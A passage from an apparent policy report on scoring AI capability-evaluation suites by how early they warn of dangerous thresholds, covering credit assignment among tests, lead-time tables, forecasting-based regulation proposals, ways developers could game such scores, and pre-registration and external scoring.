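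Removal is the right method when a developer is deciding whether to keep paying for a test, but it is a poor way to divide credit among the people who built the tests. If two tests are identical, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit even when the suite would be useless without the pair. Game theorists solve this with the Shapley value, which is the average of what a test adds across every possible order of adding the tests. At a ratio of 0.1, a test adds 0.50 if it comes first, 0.15 if second and 0.015 if third, so each of the three gets 0.22.

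Zhu's study contains the nearest published equivalent for AI. He hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. If the prediction is accurate, the hidden benchmark adds little new information about the models. With the statistical methods that worked best, several underlying factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one general index did, so the benchmarks were not entirely interchangeable.

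A test can provide earlier warning even if it doesn't raise the suite's overall hit rate. Suppose one test warns of six out of ten crossings a year ahead, and another warns of the same six and two more, but only three months ahead. Removing the first test leaves the hit rate at 80 percent but eliminates all the year-ahead warnings. Scorers should therefore measure the effect of removing a test at each lead time. They should also score detection separately, so that tests of severe abilities, which can confirm a crossing but not warn of it, still get some credit.

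### Two suites and ten cases

Suppose two suites are scored on the same ten cases, five of which end in a crossing. Suite A warns of all five crossings two months ahead and gives no false alarms. Suite B warns of three crossings twelve months ahead and gives two false alarms.

| Measure | Suite A | Suite B | Better suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time, counting misses as zero | 2 months | 7.2 months | B |
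| *H* − *F* | 1.0 | 0.2 | A |
| Usable warnings if safeguards take one month | 5 | 3 | A |
| Usable warnings if safeguards take six months | 0 | 3 | B |

The mean lead time doesn't include false alarms, and *H* − *F* doesn't account for how early warnings come. Counting usable warnings is better because it is based on what the developer needs, but it also leaves out false alarms and so scores suite B too highly.

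A crossing followed three of suite B's five warnings and two of its five silences. A developer with a cost-loss ratio below 0.4 should therefore protect itself even without a warning, and one with a ratio above 0.6 should not protect itself even after a warning. Only developers with ratios between 0.4 and 0.6 should follow suite B, and they gain at most 20 percent of the value of perfect warnings. Crossings are also unusually common in this example. If they made up a tenth of cases and the hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, suite B would be useful only to developers with ratios between about 0.07 and 0.14.

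The ten cases give stronger evidence about the suites' timing than about their hit rates. If both suites were equally likely to catch a crossing, the eight hits would be split five to three or more unevenly 44 percent of the time. But if lead time had nothing to do with the suite, suite B would have all three of the longest lead times only once in 56 times.

A developer that has the budget to run both suites can start the slowest and cheapest work when suite B warns, and pay for the rest when suite A does. If the early start leaves only two months of work, the developer will be ready for three of the five crossings, and suite B's false alarms will have triggered only the preliminary work. For the other two crossings, it will have two months to arrange temporary restrictions.

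### The nearest published proposals

As of early December 2026, no published method appears to score evaluation suites by lead time. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, comes closest. Under his proposal, a government agency or outside body would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer's current plans went ahead. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

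Abaluck wants forecasts to be as precise as the contracts on a prediction market. His example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI publicly releases a future GPT-7 without stronger biological safeguards. Access to the model must also have contributed substantially to the incident. Since such disasters are rare, the agency would test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents.

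The fixed horizons and stated probabilities would give a scorer nearly everything needed to draw a skill curve. They would also address a complaint from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, that capability evaluations measure present models more than they predict future ones. But the AI forecasters may not yet be good enough. Abaluck estimates that the best models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than the best human forecasters. Nobody has shown how much inside information would help the models.

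The forecasts that matter most are the hardest to score because, like other warnings, they can change the outcome. If a high forecast leads the regulator to block GPT-7, nobody can find out whether it was right. Low forecasts do get scored, since they let a release go ahead. After several years, the regulator might know that its low forecasts were reliable but still have no evidence about the ones that triggered a pause.

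Abaluck suggests that a rule fixed in advance should combine the separate risks into one headline figure, perhaps by taking the largest, but that could understate the total risk. If three independent dangers each have a 4 percent chance of occurring, the largest risk is 4 percent, but the chance of at least one occurring is 11.5 percent. A 10 percent threshold for regulation would be met by the second figure but not the first. Abaluck leaves the trigger level open, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action. The level should probably depend on the time horizon.

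Other published scores, such as Goel and colleagues' time-weighted one, account for the timing of forecasts but don't cover evaluation suites. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores agents' repeated forecasts of whether they will succeed at a task, and gives earlier forecasts more weight. With twelve forecasts, the first counts twelve times as much as the last. The evaluator fixes the weights beforehand, which keeps the score proper.

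*SocietyBench* (2026), a test of forecasts about social events, instead gives distant questions less weight because their outcomes are noisier. A question that resolves in a year counts about a seventh as much as one that resolves in 30 days. This is reasonable for ranking forecasters with as little noise as possible, but using it to score early warning would direct effort towards the warnings that leave the least time to act.

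### One number or a table

A single score is clear and hard to ignore. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, and a policy that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Anyone can see from these totals that the policies could improve, and can check next year whether they have. A single score also prevents a company from quoting only its most flattering result.

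But someone has to choose the weights, and they can decide the ranking. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for the European Union's code of practice on AI that makes this choice visible. It combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, using a weight *w* that the user sets:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 70, while another has 60 and 30. The first model ranks higher when *w* is 0, by 90 to 60, but the second ranks higher when *w* is 0.5, by 65 to 52. A lead-time score that added up hits, false alarms and months would have the same weakness, as suites A and B show.

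The alternative is a table with a row for each lead time. In this invented example, a suite had 50 chances to warn at each lead time, and a fifth of the resolved cases were crossings. The values are for a user that can finish protecting itself in the time available.

| Lead time | Hits | False alarms | Unresolved | *V* at α = 0.05 | *V* at α = 0.2 | *V* at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
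| 6 months | 7 of 9 | 4 of 36 | 5 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 12 months | 5 of 8 | 6 of 32 | 10 | −0.97 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 24 months | 2 of 5 | 5 of 20 | 25 | −2.10 | 0.15 | −0.27 |

A developer that needs six months and has a ratio of 0.2 can find its figure, 0.67, and ignore the rest. A user with a ratio of 0.05 can see that only the three-month warnings are worth following. The counts also show that the last row is very uncertain, since half the cases are unresolved and the 95 percent interval for the hit rate runs from 5 to 85 percent.

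Because the table has twelve values, almost any suite will beat a rival on one of them, which doesn't help a government that has to choose between two suites. The best compromise is to publish the whole table and name one cell as the headline before any results come in. A regulator concerned with model theft might choose the value at twelve months for a ratio of 0.05, while a hospital association might choose three months and 0.1. The headline is then a single number whose weights come from a real user's costs and deadlines.

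*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) supports publishing more than the headline score. It places models on a single ability scale that predicts most benchmark scores well, but notes that one number cannot fully describe what models can do, because a model may be strong at coding and weak at mathematics.

### Ways to game the score

A developer that knows the scoring method can improve its score without improving its warnings, most simply by warning about everything. In the ten cases above, a developer that always warned a year ahead would have a mean lead time of 12 months and five usable warnings, which beats both suites. Its false alarm rate would be 100 percent, so *H* − *F* would be zero. Any score that penalizes false alarms realistically defeats this strategy, provided that warnings expire and the scorer also counts the cases in which nothing happened.

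An alert threshold that is too easy has the same effect. If a company's models passed the alert threshold years ago, every later crossing of a danger threshold will seem to have come with years of notice. The company can also lengthen its apparent lead time by defining the danger threshold more strictly. If it warns in January, and its model reaches the danger threshold in April by most definitions but in September by the company's, its lead time will be scored as eight months instead of three.

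Common thresholds would prevent this. For dangers that involve misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes deriving thresholds from expected harm. It offers a minimum threshold for cyber attacks, though with important uncertainties, and finds that biology still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. An outside scorer could most easily begin with automated AI research, for which the paper proposes a simple threshold based on how much the pace of progress increases, in line with the thresholds that companies already use.

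Developers can also decide after the fact what counts as a crossing. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and that some have weakened their commitments without a clear justification. But Sarma and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance as events unfold. Developers should therefore be free to revise a threshold, but scorers should still be able to check existing warnings against the old wording, which they could not do with Google's biology alert.

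Tests can also stop giving warning without anyone intending it. A test is saturated once most new models score near the maximum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a saturated test no longer distinguishes well between them. Zhu cites a finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge in Cybench, a well-known set of hacking tasks.

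A saturated test is positive for every new model, so its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100 percent. If any single test can raise the alarm, every new model will set it off. If the rule requires two of three positives, the saturated test always supplies one, and the suite's false alarm rate rises from 3 to 19 percent. A test that is far too hard is almost never positive, so the other two must both be positive to raise the alarm, and the hit rate falls from 65 to 36 percent. Rescoring the suite with each test removed in turn would reveal both problems. When a developer replaces a saturated test, the old test's hits should not count toward the new test's record.

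### Registering warnings and scoring them outside the company

Most of these tricks fail if the developer has to record its thresholds, alarm rule and forecasts before it sees the results. Zhu, for example, recorded a prediction before his analysis that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The actual drop was 14.9 points, and he reported the prediction as failed. Without the earlier record, he could have set the threshold at 14 points and called the same result a success.

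Some warnings are too sensitive to publish immediately. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting contest for AI agents, participants commit to their forecasts on a blockchain before the outcome is known and reveal them later, with a cryptographic check that they haven't changed. A developer could use the same method to prove when it first gave a warning. It would have to reveal every forecast it committed to, since otherwise it could commit to one for each possible outcome and reveal only the correct one.

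Developers should also record their assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require companies to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate. These assumptions include that milder abilities will appear early enough to warn of dangerous ones, and that evaluators can forecast accurately. They add that a good track record could provide some confidence in the forecasts, but that no such records exist and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

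The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report chemical and biological tests, which already cover much of what a scorer would need. The table compares the most relevant criteria with what is needed for a lead-time score.

| What STREAM has developers report | What a lead-time score needs as well |
|---|---|
| Which results would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether evaluators decided this before testing | The date of that decision |
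| What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this publicly or with a credible third party | Access to the registered version for the scorer |
| How performance may improve over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 for open-weight models, and when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold | A probability for each horizon, because STREAM also accepts predictions in words |
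| How long staff had to consider the results before release | The dates on which staff reached a conclusion and told the public |

STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer whose predictions were always wrong could still get full marks. It would take little work to fix this by having each new report list the predictions in the previous one and state what happened.

Somebody other than the developer should then do the scoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that companies separate the staff who assess models from those who develop them. This helps, but both groups still work for a company that wants to release its product. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies' policies made no commitment to involve internal auditors.

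According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), companies often give outsiders who run the tests themselves too little time with a model to draw out its abilities properly, which leaves them with low confidence in their results. Longer access would give better answers but might delay releases. Scoring past warnings is much less demanding, because the scorer needs only the dated forecasts, the test results and occasional access to an older model to determine when a crossing happened. None of this has to delay a release.
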